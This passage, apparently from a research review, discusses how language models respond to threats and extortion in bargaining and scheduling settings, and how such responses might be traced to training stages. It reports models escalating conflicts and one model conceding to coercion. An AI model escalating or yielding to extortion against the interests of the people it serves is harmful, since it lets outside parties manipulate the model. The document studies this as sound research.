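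The job a model is given probably matters too. A reviewer has a written standard to apply and can do its job even if it rejects the work, but a scheduling assistant that ends up without a meeting has failed at its task. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma were both targets in the two settings, and neither model's training changed between them. The differences in how each responded must therefore come from the situation, including the wording of its instructions, and not from a difference in training.

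Models also respond differently when they give advice. When Oesterheld and colleagues asked models what somebody else should do about a threat, some seemed never to recommend giving in until a longer prompt told them when to do so. An adviser doesn't suffer the consequences of refusing, and people also tend to be braver on behalf of others.

### Tracing the behaviour to a stage of training

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning on human ratings, since raters tend to prefer diplomatic answers. He thinks this training set a high threshold for escalation, which a deadline could overcome. He accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this, because the training details are private and other explanations, such as a different base model, would fit equally well.

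He suggests that concessions were missing either because training makes escalation easier to learn than surrender or because the models thought any concession would ruin their reputation. That belief could come from pretraining on Cold War strategists, who wrote a great deal about credibility, or from later training that rewarded winning. The scheduling results are just as ambiguous. Gemma could have given up the slot because raters liked obliging answers, because reinforcement learning had trained it to finish tasks, or because assistants in human writing usually do what they are told.

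Comparing models from different companies doesn't solve this, since they differ in their training text, size and every later stage of training. Jung and colleagues' two groups aren't a comparison of training methods either. The DeepSeek model learned to reason by imitating a larger model's answers, without any reinforcement learning of its own. It clearly distinguished generous opponents from extortionate ones, while Olmo, which did go through reinforcement learning, hardly did.

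Researchers need to test the same model at several points in its training. The comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions did this for bargaining, but not for threats. Olmo would be a good model to start with because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released versions from before and after each main stage of training. Researchers could give each version the same ransom notes and see after which stage the refusal rate changes.
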